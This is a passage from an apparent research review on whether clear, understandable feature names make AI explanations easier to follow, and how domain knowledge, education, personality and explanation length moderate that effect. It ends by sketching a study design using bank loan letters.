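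In this example, a one-point increase in understandability helps everyone equally, and knowledge only affects how many points each group gains. Nurses did not benefit because nothing became clearer to them. A researcher who used the combined score would see the same improvement, from 3.4 to 4.8, lead to a large benefit for patients and none for nurses, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that medical knowledge moderates the effect of clear features.

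Knowledge would be a moderator in the stricter sense if, for example, a one-point increase in a feature's understandability rating had an effect of ten percentage points for patients but only four for nurses, with each group rating the features for itself. Testing this would require some features that nurses also find hard to understand.

This distinction matters for the inference from understandable features to understandable explanations, because that inference is about how much each added point of feature understandability makes an explanation easier to understand. A hospital choosing features may not care about the distinction, since it mainly wants to know who will benefit. In October 2026, Rossberg and colleagues had members of the public both rate the features and judge the explanations. Using the same population for both tasks was sensible, but without data on what each participant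 knew, the study can't show whether knowledge explains why some people preferred the importance-only version.

### Who should gain most?

The simplest prediction is that novices benefit most from understandable features, because experts have little room to improve. If nurses already answer 95% of questions about gtp correctly, no other feature can raise their accuracy by more than five percentage points.

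A second possibility is that experts gain nothing or even do worse. Educational psychologists call it the expertise reversal effect when teaching that helps beginners stops helping, or does harm, as learners become more expert. The usual explanation is that experts waste effort on material they already know, as a nurse might if every explanation defined gtp.

Replacing gtp with weight could also harm nurses, but for a different reason. A raised gtp can be a sign of heavy drinking, and a nurse may know that heavy drinkers often smoke. She may therefore see gtp as precise and as a sensible reason for the prediction, and see weight as neither. Findings about expertise reversal would not directly apply, because the harm would come from missing information rather than from having too much to read.

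It is also possible that readers need some domain knowledge before clear features can help them. Someone who knows nothing about lending understands the word "debt" but may not know that banks compare a person's debt with their income. Such a reader would understand the explanation "your debt of 15,000 is above average" but not why the same debt might be acceptable for a higher earner.

All three predictions could be right for different readers. Suppose clear features add 3 percentage points for people who know nothing about lending, 15 for people who know a little, and none for loan officers. Knowledge would appear to increase the benefit in a study of the first two groups and to reduce it in a study of the last two. A study of beginners and loan officers might find no significant difference in benefit.

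### When the model does what people expect

Four experiments with a total of 720 people come close to comparing familiar features with unfamiliar ones. Some participants used SafeLimit, the app from Warren and colleagues' earlier study of predictions about drink-driving. The others used ChemSafe, an invented app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle.

The psychologists made ChemSafe by renaming SafeLimit's features. A person's weight became an "occupational exposure limit", units of alcohol became pH, and stomach fullness became a "PNEC rating". The numbers and the logic of each case stayed the same, so the apps differed mainly in how much people knew about their subject and features.

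Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without seeing a decision or an explanation. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision. In the other two they said whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves, and the psychologists counted an answer as accurate if it matched the app's decision.

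The psychologists also ran each task with an app that was always wrong. They reversed its decisions and its explanations so that, for example, drinking less alcohol supposedly put someone over the limit.

| Task | App's decisions | Accuracy, SafeLimit | Accuracy, ChemSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decision | Correct | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | Correct | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app's decision | Reversed | 42% | 52% |
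| Make one's own decision | Reversed | 43% | 53% |

Guessing gives 50%, and all four differences between the apps are statistically significant. Familiar features helped when the app worked as people expected and hurt when it didn't. People also rated SafeLimit's explanations as more helpful than ChemSafe's when the app was right, and less helpful when it was wrong.

The two prediction experiments suggest why. With SafeLimit, accuracy was 66% for the correct app and 42% for the reversed one, an average of 54%, which was the same as the average with ChemSafe. If familiar features had helped people learn how the app worked, SafeLimit's users should have done better on average. They seem instead to have relied on what they already believed about alcohol, which matched one version of the app and contradicted the other. They were also more confident than ChemSafe's users in all four experiments,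 including the two in which they did worse than guessing.

The psychologists acknowledge that an app that is wrong about every case is artificial. Some participants may have understood the reversed explanations but refused to believe them, which was sensible when the task was to decide whether to drive. The comparison of averages is also rough because each experiment had different participants.

These experiments show that people do better overall with familiar features when the model is right. They don't show that familiarity makes explanations more useful, because every participant saw explanations. The psychologists did compare counterfactual explanations with causal ones, but familiarity did not significantly change the difference in any experiment.

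For the bank, the results suggest that the benefit of a clear feature depends on whether the model uses it the way readers expect. Most applicants believe that debt counts against them, so they will easily follow a letter that gives high debt as a reason for refusal. If a quirk in the data led the model to count high debt in an applicant's favor, their familiarity with debt could make the letter harder to accept than one about an obscure ratio.

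In a study of explanations for a university admissions algorithm, researchers hid the names of some features to keep people from answering questions by common sense alone. They asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Hiding the names works for comparing interfaces, but it can't show whether clear feature names help.

### Knowing the subject

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two prediction tasks and included a control group that saw no explanations. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other was to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task.

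The main experiments had 782 participants in the reoffending task and 561 in the forest task. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's answer. Everyone outside the control group saw one of four kinds of explanation. One kind, feature contribution, shows how much each feature changed a single prediction, as SHAP values do.

The researchers tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. For the forest task, *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations provided none of these benefits. For the reoffending task, feature contributions provided more of these benefits than other kinds of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve people's trust. A longer paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments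 and reports that feature contributions also did well on the familiar task when the model was complex.

This supports the idea that people need some knowledge before an explanation can help them. It is also closer to evidence of moderation than the ChemSafe results are, because the control groups allow us to measure what the explanations added on each task.

However, the two tasks differed in their data and features as well as in how much people knew about them, and one may have been easier to explain. The forest experiment was also smaller, with about 112 people per group compared with about 156, so it was more likely to miss a real benefit. An explanation may have similar effects on two tasks even if only one of the effects is statistically significant. To show moderation, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

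The participants also probably didn't know about reoffending the way a nurse knows about blood tests. They felt they knew more about crime than about forests, but they may only have had more opinions about it. A probation officer might react very differently to the same explanations.

A more direct approach is to give people the knowledge. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022) describes an experiment in which non-experts invested money in a simulated lending market with the help of an AI assistant. Some of them had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as useful. Those who had it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their overall investing performance was no better.

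The researchers controlled who received the knowledge, so they could treat it as a cause. Comparing nurses with patients doesn't allow this, because the two groups also differ in education, jobs and experience of hospitals. The drawback is that reading some expert advice is very different from years of practice.

The lending experiment shows the effect of knowledge alone. To test whether knowledge changes the effect of clear features, the researchers would also have had to vary the features, for example by giving half of each group explanations about "income" and the other half explanations about "character". *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on financial decisions by non-experts, gives a more positive view of performance, listing better task performance among the benefits of adding expert knowledge to explanations. This also concerns the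 value of knowledge rather than the value of clear features to people who have it.

### When people already know the answer

The clearest hint that explanations can hinder knowledgeable people comes from research on language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions with a language model's answers. Each person judged eight answers as correct or incorrect, and four were correct.

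The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they judged the model's answer correctly.

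| Familiarity with the question | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might be able to solve it | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Every kind of explanation helped people who weren't sure of the solution, and none helped people who said they knew it. The full reasoning and the arguments for and against hurt this second group most. The arguments against gave people reasons to doubt correct answers, while the full reasoning made participants as a whole more likely to accept the model's answers. Readers' knowledge therefore moderated the effect of explanations, in what looks like expertise reversal.

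The evidence is limited, though, because people seldom said they knew the solution, and Palod and colleagues report no test of whether the effect differed between levels of familiarity. The published percentages imply that the top row of the table is based on about 35 judgements without an explanation and only 11 to 24 for each kind of explanation. For example, 61.5% appears to be 8 out of 13.

Combining the four kinds of explanation gives a rough test. People who knew the solution were about 72% accurate with an explanation and 80% without one. Everyone else was about 58% accurate with an explanation and 47% without one. The effect of explanations was about 19 percentage points worse for people who knew the solution, with a standard error of about 10. This difference is suggestive but could be due to chance, especially because each person contributed up to eight judgements, which are therefore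 not independent.

The comparison is also flawed because only people who said they knew the solution had to give their own answer before seeing the model's. Writing down an answer first may have changed how they used the explanation, regardless of what they knew. The questions they said they knew the solution to were probably also easier.

The same data suggest that how often people agree with an explanation can be a misleading measure of its quality. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Among people who could not solve the problem, false trust was nearly the same with an argument for the answer (53.6%) as without an explanation (54.3%), but fell to 43.9% with the full reasoning.

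None of this research changed a model's features. An argument about a physics problem is longer and more complicated than an explanation such as "your debt is above average", and a loan officer can ignore a short sentence more easily than a page of reasoning. So if expertise reversal occurs with explanations based on features, it may well be weaker.

### What a degree stands for

Rossberg and colleagues named education level as another possible moderator. Education level is easy to record, but it is an imperfect sign of the several skills that help someone read a bank's letter, and understandable features may help with only some of those skills.

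Reading skill may matter because the explanations in the October study contained phrases such as "detracted from this prediction", which some people will find difficult whatever the features are. Readers with weak numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, may know what a credit score is but still struggle to judge whether a particular score is high, even when shown the range. Graph literacy, the ability to read charts, matters when SHAP values are shown in a chart but not when the explanation is a sentence. AI literacy includes knowing what an explanation can't show, such as whether a slightly higher income would have changed the bank's decision.

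Vocabulary and numeracy could moderate the effect in opposite directions. If non-graduates are less likely to know technical words, replacing those words should help them more than it helps graduates. But if they are also more likely to struggle with the numbers, clearer names may leave them just as confused. A study that recorded only education might then find no moderation, even though vocabulary and numeracy both mattered.

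A degree can also reflect domain knowledge. If most of the graduates in a sample were nurses, education might seem to change the effect of replacing gtp, even though the cause was their medical training and a law degree would not have the same effect.

The admissions experiment is one of the few that tested whether education changes how much people gain from explanations. It recruited 199 participants online in 2018, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. A control group saw only a list of the attributes that the algorithm considered. Everyone else used one of four interfaces. Two let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while the other two showed fixed examples. One interface of each type also showed how the attributes added up to the decision.

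Participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. Those who could change the details answered about two more correctly than those who saw fixed examples. Displaying the calculation increased the number of correct answers by about one.

Graduates also did better, but the researchers found no significant evidence that education changed the benefit of either addition. They concluded that the benefits did not depend on education, though their own estimates make this less certain. The table shows how many more questions graduates answered correctly than non-graduates with each version, according to the published regression.

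| Version of the interface | Estimated advantage of graduates, out of 12 questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed examples, calculation hidden | 1.11 |
| Fixed examples, calculation shown | 0.56 |
| Adjustable details, calculation hidden | 0.21 |
| Adjustable details, calculation shown | −0.34 |

The graduates' advantage shrinks as the explanation improves, as we would expect if better explanations helped non-graduates more, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The benefit of being able to change the details was an estimated 0.90 questions smaller for graduates than for non-graduates, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 smaller to 0.4 larger. A true difference of one or two questions would be large compared with the average benefit of two, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

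In the published regression, among people who saw fixed examples with the calculation hidden, each extra point of technical literacy was associated with a 0.59-point increase in self-rated understanding on a seven-point scale. Their quiz scores did not rise with technical literacy, and the estimate was slightly negative. If a study of clear features used only ratings, people who are comfortable with technology might appear to understand everything, which would leave little room for clear features to raise their ratings.

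### Do skilled readers gain more?

Research on charts shows the same separation. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled readers benefit from more complex displays of SHAP values. Their model predicted Boston house prices from 12 features, including the number of rooms and the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air.

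The simplest display was a bar chart of the features' contributions. A waterfall plot joined the bars end to end, so people could follow the sum from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot arranged the positive and negative contributions along a line, pointing in opposite directions. Each participant saw two of the three and answered nine questions about each. After testing 267 people, the researchers redesigned the waterfall and force plots and tested them on another 279.

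In the combined sample of 546 people, neither visual skills nor knowledge of AI significantly changed which charts people understood best. Cognitive skills had small and inconsistent effects. For example, people with higher cognitive skills did somewhat better on questions about adding contributions together when they used the bar chart, but not when they used the waterfall plot, which was designed to show the addition. The researchers had expected people who scored higher on any of these three measures to gain from the complex charts.

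This is a proper test of moderation in a large sample, and it counts against the idea that experts need more sophisticated charts. It is weaker evidence about education, because the first study admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree and the second recruited a similar group. If the people who struggle most with charts have no degree, the studies missed them. Participants also rated their own skills, and people who read charts badly may not know it.

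Collaris and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI considered the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The researchers don't establish why. Still, people with technical knowledge may not be the best judges of whether an explanation is clear.

Knowledge of housing may have caused mistakes as well. In one question, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values don't show this, but 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime makes a house cheaper. Participants who didn't know what a feature meant would have had less reason to guess.

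Everyone in these studies read about the same 12 features, so the results show whether skill changes how much a better chart helps, but not whether it changes how much a clearer feature helps. The same charts included obscure features, such as nitrogen oxides, and clear ones, such as the number of rooms, so a similar experiment could compare questions about the two kinds.

### Willingness to think

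People also differ in how much effort they are willing to put into reading. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) studied the need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Although the title refers to "cognitive capabilities", the need for cognition is a personality trait rather than an ability.

The 288 participants decided whether to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw only a model's prediction, and 192 saw a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Most had little experience with loan decisions. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with a low one (p = .78), and they did not find the task significantly less demanding (p = .47).

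The estimate for accuracy is fairly precise. If people with a low need for cognition made the right decision 60% of the time, the results would be consistent with a rate of about 56% to 65% for people with a high need for cognition. A large overall difference in accuracy is therefore unlikely in this task. But the paper doesn't report whether explanations improved one group's decisions more than the other's. The groups could be equally accurate with explanations even if one would have done much worse without them.

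The explanations may also have provided little benefit for the trait to increase or reduce. Those that listed the features' contributions did not significantly raise accuracy at the study's strict threshold of .01 (p = .035).

Earlier studies that Cau and Spano describe found that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations, though not consistently. When people used a music recommender to build a playlist, explanations made those with a low need for cognition more confident and those with a high one less confident. A follow-up by the same team found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. In nutrition research, people with a high need for cognition learned more than others from explanations that came without a recommendation.

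The playlist researchers suggested that their two studies differed because users had to open the explanations in the first but always saw them in the second. Personality may therefore matter most when people can choose whether to read. A bank's customers always have that choice, and those who dislike effort may stop before reaching the features at the end of the letter.

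## Does the effect depend on the length of the explanation?

The length of an explanation could change how much clear features help. A customer who gives up on a bank's letter halfway through won't see an unclear feature in the last line, and another might read the whole letter but remember nothing, however clear each feature was. An explanation can be long in several ways, though, and these may not have the same effect.

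### Four kinds of length

An explanation can include many features, words, steps of reasoning, or unfamiliar terms. The table shows that a bank can change some of these without changing others. The technical versions use real lending terms without explaining them.

| Version | Explanation | Features | Words | Unfamiliar terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | The model predicts refusal because your debt is above average and your income is below average. | 2 | 16 | 0 |
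| Short, technical | The model predicts refusal because your DTI is above average and your tradeline age is below average. | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Long, plain | The model predicts refusal because your debt is above average, your income is below average, your savings are below average, your missed payments are above average and your time in your job is below average. | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Long, technical | The model predicts refusal because your DTI is above average, your tradeline age is below average, your LTV is above average, your revolving utilisation is above average and your charge-offs are above average. | 5 | 33 | 5 |

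The reader can understand each reason in these letters without combining it with another. A letter with more steps of reasoning might be: "Your debt is above average. People with more debt have higher monthly repayments. Higher repayments leave less money for a new loan. The model therefore predicts refusal." This letter names only one feature, but it is 27 words long, and a reader who doesn't follow a middle step won't see why the debt matters.

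The bank could add definitions to the short technical letter: "The model predicts refusal because your DTI (the share of your monthly income that goes on debt repayments) is above average and your tradeline age (the average time since you opened your credit accounts) is below average." This should be easier to understand, but at 37 words it is longer than the plain letter with five features. The bank could also replace the terms with their meanings: "The model predicts refusal because debt repayments take up an above-average share of your monthly income and you opened your credit accounts more recently than average." This version has 26 words and no terms that the applicant would need to look up.

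Because definitions add words, researchers can't easily separate the effect of a definition from the effect of length. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which describing a benefit or mentioning what other people do made some explanations longer. Differences in word count did not significantly predict what participants chose (p = .28), and the paper argues against adjusting the main results for length because this would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

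### One hard term or several?

Rossberg and colleagues gave every model five features in both of their 2026 studies, so neither study can show whether clear features help more or less as explanations get longer.

It could go either way. The table below gives invented quiz scores for the four loan letters under different assumptions about readers.

| Assumption | Short, technical | Short, plain | Long, technical | Long, plain |
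|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unfamiliar term costs 6 percentage points | 78% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| One unfamiliar term costs 20 percentage points, and any others cost nothing | 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Readers lose track of any list of five features | 78% | 90% | 50% | 52% |

If the effort of understanding each unfamiliar feature adds up, plain features raise scores by 30 percentage points in the long letter and 12 in the short one. If readers give up at the first unfamiliar term, plain features raise scores by 20 points in both, and length isn't a moderator. If five features are too many to follow, plain features help in the short letter but make almost no difference in the long one.

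One unfamiliar term might also make a short explanation harder to understand than a long one. An applicant who doesn't know what "DTI" means misses half of the reasons in a letter that lists two features, but only a fifth in a letter that lists five.

In their April paper, Rossberg and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether the number of hard features matters more than the presence of one. They raised the issue again in October, when they suggested interviewing users about specialised terms. The answer affects what a developer should expect from replacing only some of the hard features. Going from three unfamiliar terms to one would be a large improvement if each term makes the explanation harder to understand, but it wouldn't help if a single term is enough to put readers off.

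The October medical explanations come close to this case, because the understandability-aware version cut the medical terms from three to one, leaving only haemoglobin. The two versions got nearly identical ratings, as we would expect if a single medical term is enough to make an explanation hard to understand. But people preferred the clearer version in the choice task, which fits better with each term adding to the difficulty. Many participants probably knew roughly what haemoglobin is, so the study isn't a good test of either idea.

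### What slows readers down

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tried to find out which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest to use. They recruited 600 people online and told them that a machine-learning system had studied the food preferences of a group of aliens. Participants saw rules about what one alien likes in different situations, some facts about the current situation, and a recommended meal. They then judged whether the meal fitted the rules. In a parallel version, the aliens had symptoms and the system recommended medicines. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

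Some rules used concepts that the researchers had defined for the experiment. For example, "windy" could mean that the alien was checking the news or coughing. A bank uses "character" in a similar way.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran new versions of the experiments with 900 recruits and added two tasks. In forward simulation, participants predicted a recommendation that would suit the alien. In the other task, they worked out whether changing one fact would change the answer. In both years, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, leaving 452 participants in 2018 and 367 in 2019.

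The table shows how many seconds each change added to response times for correct answers. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions, and a negative number means people were faster.

| Change to the explanation | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in the recommendation part of each line | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more specially defined concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
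| Writing out a concept's meaning instead of naming it | −15.3 to −11.8 | −13.0 to −7.9 |
| Repeating a condition one more time | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

In the 2019 study, going from one defined concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. This suggests a bank should worry more about unusual terms than about the number of reasons in its letter. However, participants needed every defined concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply to the case. A bank's letter contains only features that affected the prediction, so an extra feature may take longer to process than an extra line of rules did.

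People were faster when a concept's meaning appeared directly in the rule than when the concept had a name, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If the same is true of loan letters, "debt repayments take up an above-average share of your monthly income" would be quicker to read than a sentence that uses "DTI" and defines it in a glossary at the bottom of the page.

People who take longer may still understand just as well. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did not use it to measure effort, because the timer kept running while participants entered their ratings.

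Narayanan and colleagues concluded that complexity had little effect on accuracy, but the effects they estimated for the number of lines aren't trivial. The paper describes these estimates as logistic regression weights, but their standard errors are too small for that, so they are probably changes in the share of correct answers. If so, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the food tasks and 14 in the medicine tasks, although only the medicine result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Each defined concept seems to have raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points in the medicine tasks, perhaps because harder text made people concentrate. Lage and colleagues found neither effect, and no other change they made to the explanations significantly altered accuracy.

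The task mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the 2019 experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a change in the facts would change the answer than to do forward simulation, and their odds of being right were more than three-quarters lower. Loan applicants face this kind of question when they wonder whether paying off some debt would change the bank's decision.

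The participants had no time limit. Lage and colleagues expect that under time pressure, complexity would cause mistakes instead of delays, and time limits did make people much less accurate in their pilot studies. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) later found that the value of keeping explanations brief depended on how much mental effort users could spare. They predicted this with simulated users, then confirmed it with real people. An applicant reading a letter on a crowded bus may therefore need a shorter explanation than a participant in a paid study.

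### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first experiment, some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had a model that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the model's formula, including how much each feature added to the price, and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for ordinary apartments.

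Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that, compared with people who saw no formula, errors were about 0.8 standard deviations smaller with the two-feature formula and about 0.3 standard deviations larger with the eight-feature formula. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

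Almost anyone can understand features such as the number of bathrooms, so this is evidence that length can overwhelm readers even when the features are clear. But the longer formula also required more arithmetic, and the difficulty may have come more from the six extra calculations than from the six extra features. Readers of a bank's letter don't have to calculate anything. The experiment had no version with obscure features, so it can't show whether clear features help more when there are two of them or eight.

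People who saw either formula were also less likely to correct one of the model's mistakes than people who saw none. The model overvalued the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and among them the difference almost disappeared. The extra text helped these participants by drawing their attention to what was unusual.

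### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people estimated how likely a language model was to have answered a question correctly. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

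The researchers had the models write long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, and short ones, with medians of 24 to 34 words. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Within each length, the text expressed low, medium or high confidence.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The evidence that confidence differed between long and short explanations was strong: the data were 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. But long explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, people were more confident in the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

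People might rate an explanation with added definitions higher just because it is longer. This is a problem for any study that measures the benefit of definitions by asking people how well they understood. When Bove and colleagues added context to explanations of insurance prices, satisfaction rose much more clearly than the number of correct answers, and the added length could be part of the reason.

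However, an explanation of a fact gives a reader reasons to believe it, while the bank's letter explains a prediction that the applicant already knows. A longer letter may make a reader more confident that the bank was right to refuse the loan, more confident that they understand why it did, or both. The results of Steyvers and colleagues are mainly relevant to the first effect.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that people may notice mistakes best in medium-length answers. They asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 of a language model's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct, and they had planted a false conclusion in each of the other seven. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length.

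| Model's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The figures are the estimated chances that a participant judged the answer correctly. The differences between incorrect answers may not be due to length. Friedman and colleagues gave each question only one answer, of one length, so the medium answers may have contained more obvious mistakes. The seven incorrect answers were split between three lengths, so each percentage in the top row depends on only two or three questions on average. The confidence intervals are also wide, from 36% to 71% for medium answers and from 17% to 49% for long ones.

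### When more detail is worth it

The best argument for a longer explanation is that a short one can leave out something the reader needs. Nofshin and colleagues contrast a rejected loan applicant with an employee who checks whether the model used illegal information such as gender or race. The applicant may want only the most important reasons, but the employee needs to see every feature that affected the prediction, however slightly, because a list of the top two could omit an illegal one ranked third.

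A bank can also keep its letters short and complete by giving the model fewer features, though this may make the model less accurate, as it did with the medical data.

Completeness can also help ordinary users. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which complete explanations were important for helping people understand accurately how a recommendation system worked. This general understanding is most useful to people who see many predictions from the same model, such as loan officers, and less useful to an applicant who receives one letter.

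More recently, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations that highlighted the part of a time series on which a model's prediction depended. When the researchers moved the highlighting partly away from the right place, people became worse at predicting the model's output, and with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct they did little better than chance. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the output well. These inaccurate explanations highlighted the wrong place, whereas a short letter that omits minor features can still be right about the major ones, so leaving something out may do less harm.

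Rossberg and colleagues suggest that explanations should be shorter for laypeople, who may have less time, and longer for practitioners and data scientists, who may be willing to read more. This is plausible for people whose job is to check a model, but not for every expert. A busy doctor may have less time than a patient, and already knows the medical terms. In *ContextualSHAP*, text written for the context helped laypeople, but two doctors gained little from it because they could interpret the SHAP output themselves. Two doctors are too few to settle the matter, but their reaction fits with *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of software for breast cancer care, which found that concise explanations focused on relevant information had the greatest potential to reduce mental load.

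Lage and colleagues cite research by Bussone and colleagues on software that supports clinical decisions, in which very detailed explanations increased experts' trust but also led them to rely on the system too much. Short explanations avoided this overreliance but lowered trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews conflicting findings. Detailed explanations raised trust in some research and lowered it in other research, and in one comparison the amount of information made no significant difference to how well people did a task.

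A bank could avoid choosing one length for everyone by sending a short letter and offering more detail on request. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this layering to prevent overload. The letter could give the two main reasons and say that three smaller factors also counted, with a link to all five and to a definition of each term. Some evidence supports showing less at first. In a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, *Less or More* (2025) found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the AI when the device adapted how it presented explanations instead of always showing them in full. But this result doesn't rule out a loss of understanding, and the study didn't compare clear features with obscure ones.

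Layers would probably work better for "DTI" than for "character", because few applicants will follow a link to the definition of a word they think they know.

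## What study would show whether the effect holds, and for whom?

Psychologists came close to the right experiment when they turned the drink-driving app SafeLimit into the chemical-safety app ChemSafe, but renaming the features also changed the subject. We can't tell whether people did worse with ChemSafe because the feature names were obscure or because they knew nothing about chemicals. A better study would keep the subject the same and change only how clearly each name describes its feature.

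### One model, two sets of names

Suppose a bank has one model for personal loans and another for mortgages, each with 12 features. Researchers take some of the models' past predictions and write two versions of each explanation, one with the bank's column names, such as "DTI", and one with plain names, such as "share of income spent on debt repayments". The model, the prediction, the applicant's values and the order of the reasons stay the same, so any difference in understanding must come from the names. Someone who knows the data should check that the plain names are accurate. For example, "liver test result" is clearer than "gtp" but could refer to several enzymes.

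Each participant reads letters that use column names for one model and plain names for the other. Half of the participants get the opposite pairing. The study needs two models because people who had already read the plain name for DTI might work out what "DTI" meant when they saw it later. Half of the participants read short letters with two reasons, and the other half read long letters with five.

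Smaller groups can test other ways of making an explanation clearer, and check what the explanations themselves contribute:

| Group | What participants compare | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Column names and plain names | Whether clearer names help, and whom |
| Definitions | Column names with and without definitions | Whether explaining a term helps |
| Replacement | Letters from the original model and from one retrained on clearer features | Whether changing the model helps |
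| No explanation | Applicants and predictions with column names and plain names, but no reasons | Whether clear names help people predict the model without any explanation |

The letters without definitions should include a sentence of similar length that explains nothing, such as "This figure comes from your application and your credit file." Otherwise, people might prefer the letters with definitions only because they are longer.

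Replacing features changes the model, so that condition needs a separate group. The researchers should use only applicants for whom both models make the same prediction. Participants might still prefer the new model's explanations because they approve of the reasons given. Even so, a bank would want to know whether retraining a model helps readers more than renaming its columns, which costs almost nothing.

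The main outcomes are scores on a quiz and on forward simulation, because both tasks have right answers. The quiz should include some questions that the letter can't answer, with "cannot tell from this explanation" as the correct response. For each set of names, participants answer eight quiz questions and predict the model's output for eight new applicants. They also rate how well they understood the explanation, so that the researchers can check whether the ratings match performance.

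A team without access to a bank's records could use HELOC, a public dataset of applications for credit secured on a home. Xuan and colleagues used it for their chatbot study, but they kept only six of its 23 features and presented the task as a request for a higher credit card limit, which they thought participants would find more familiar.

### Did the names become clearer?

The study can test whether clearer names help only if the new names are clearer than the old ones. The researchers should therefore ask people from the same audience to rate both versions of every name with the Feature Understandability Scale. These raters shouldn't also take the quiz, because rating a name might make them pay more attention to it.

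The main outcome would be the mean of the items on understanding and measurement. The items on whether the model should use the feature are a useful comparison, since renaming a feature shouldn't change them much. The method Rossberg and colleagues used in October 2026 raised the mean score only slightly, so a pilot could select names that differ by at least one point on the understanding items to give the clearer version a fair chance to have an effect.

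Loan officers and members of the public should rate the feature names separately, because Rossberg and colleagues designed the scale for a specific audience and "DTI" may already be clear to a loan officer.

### What readers know

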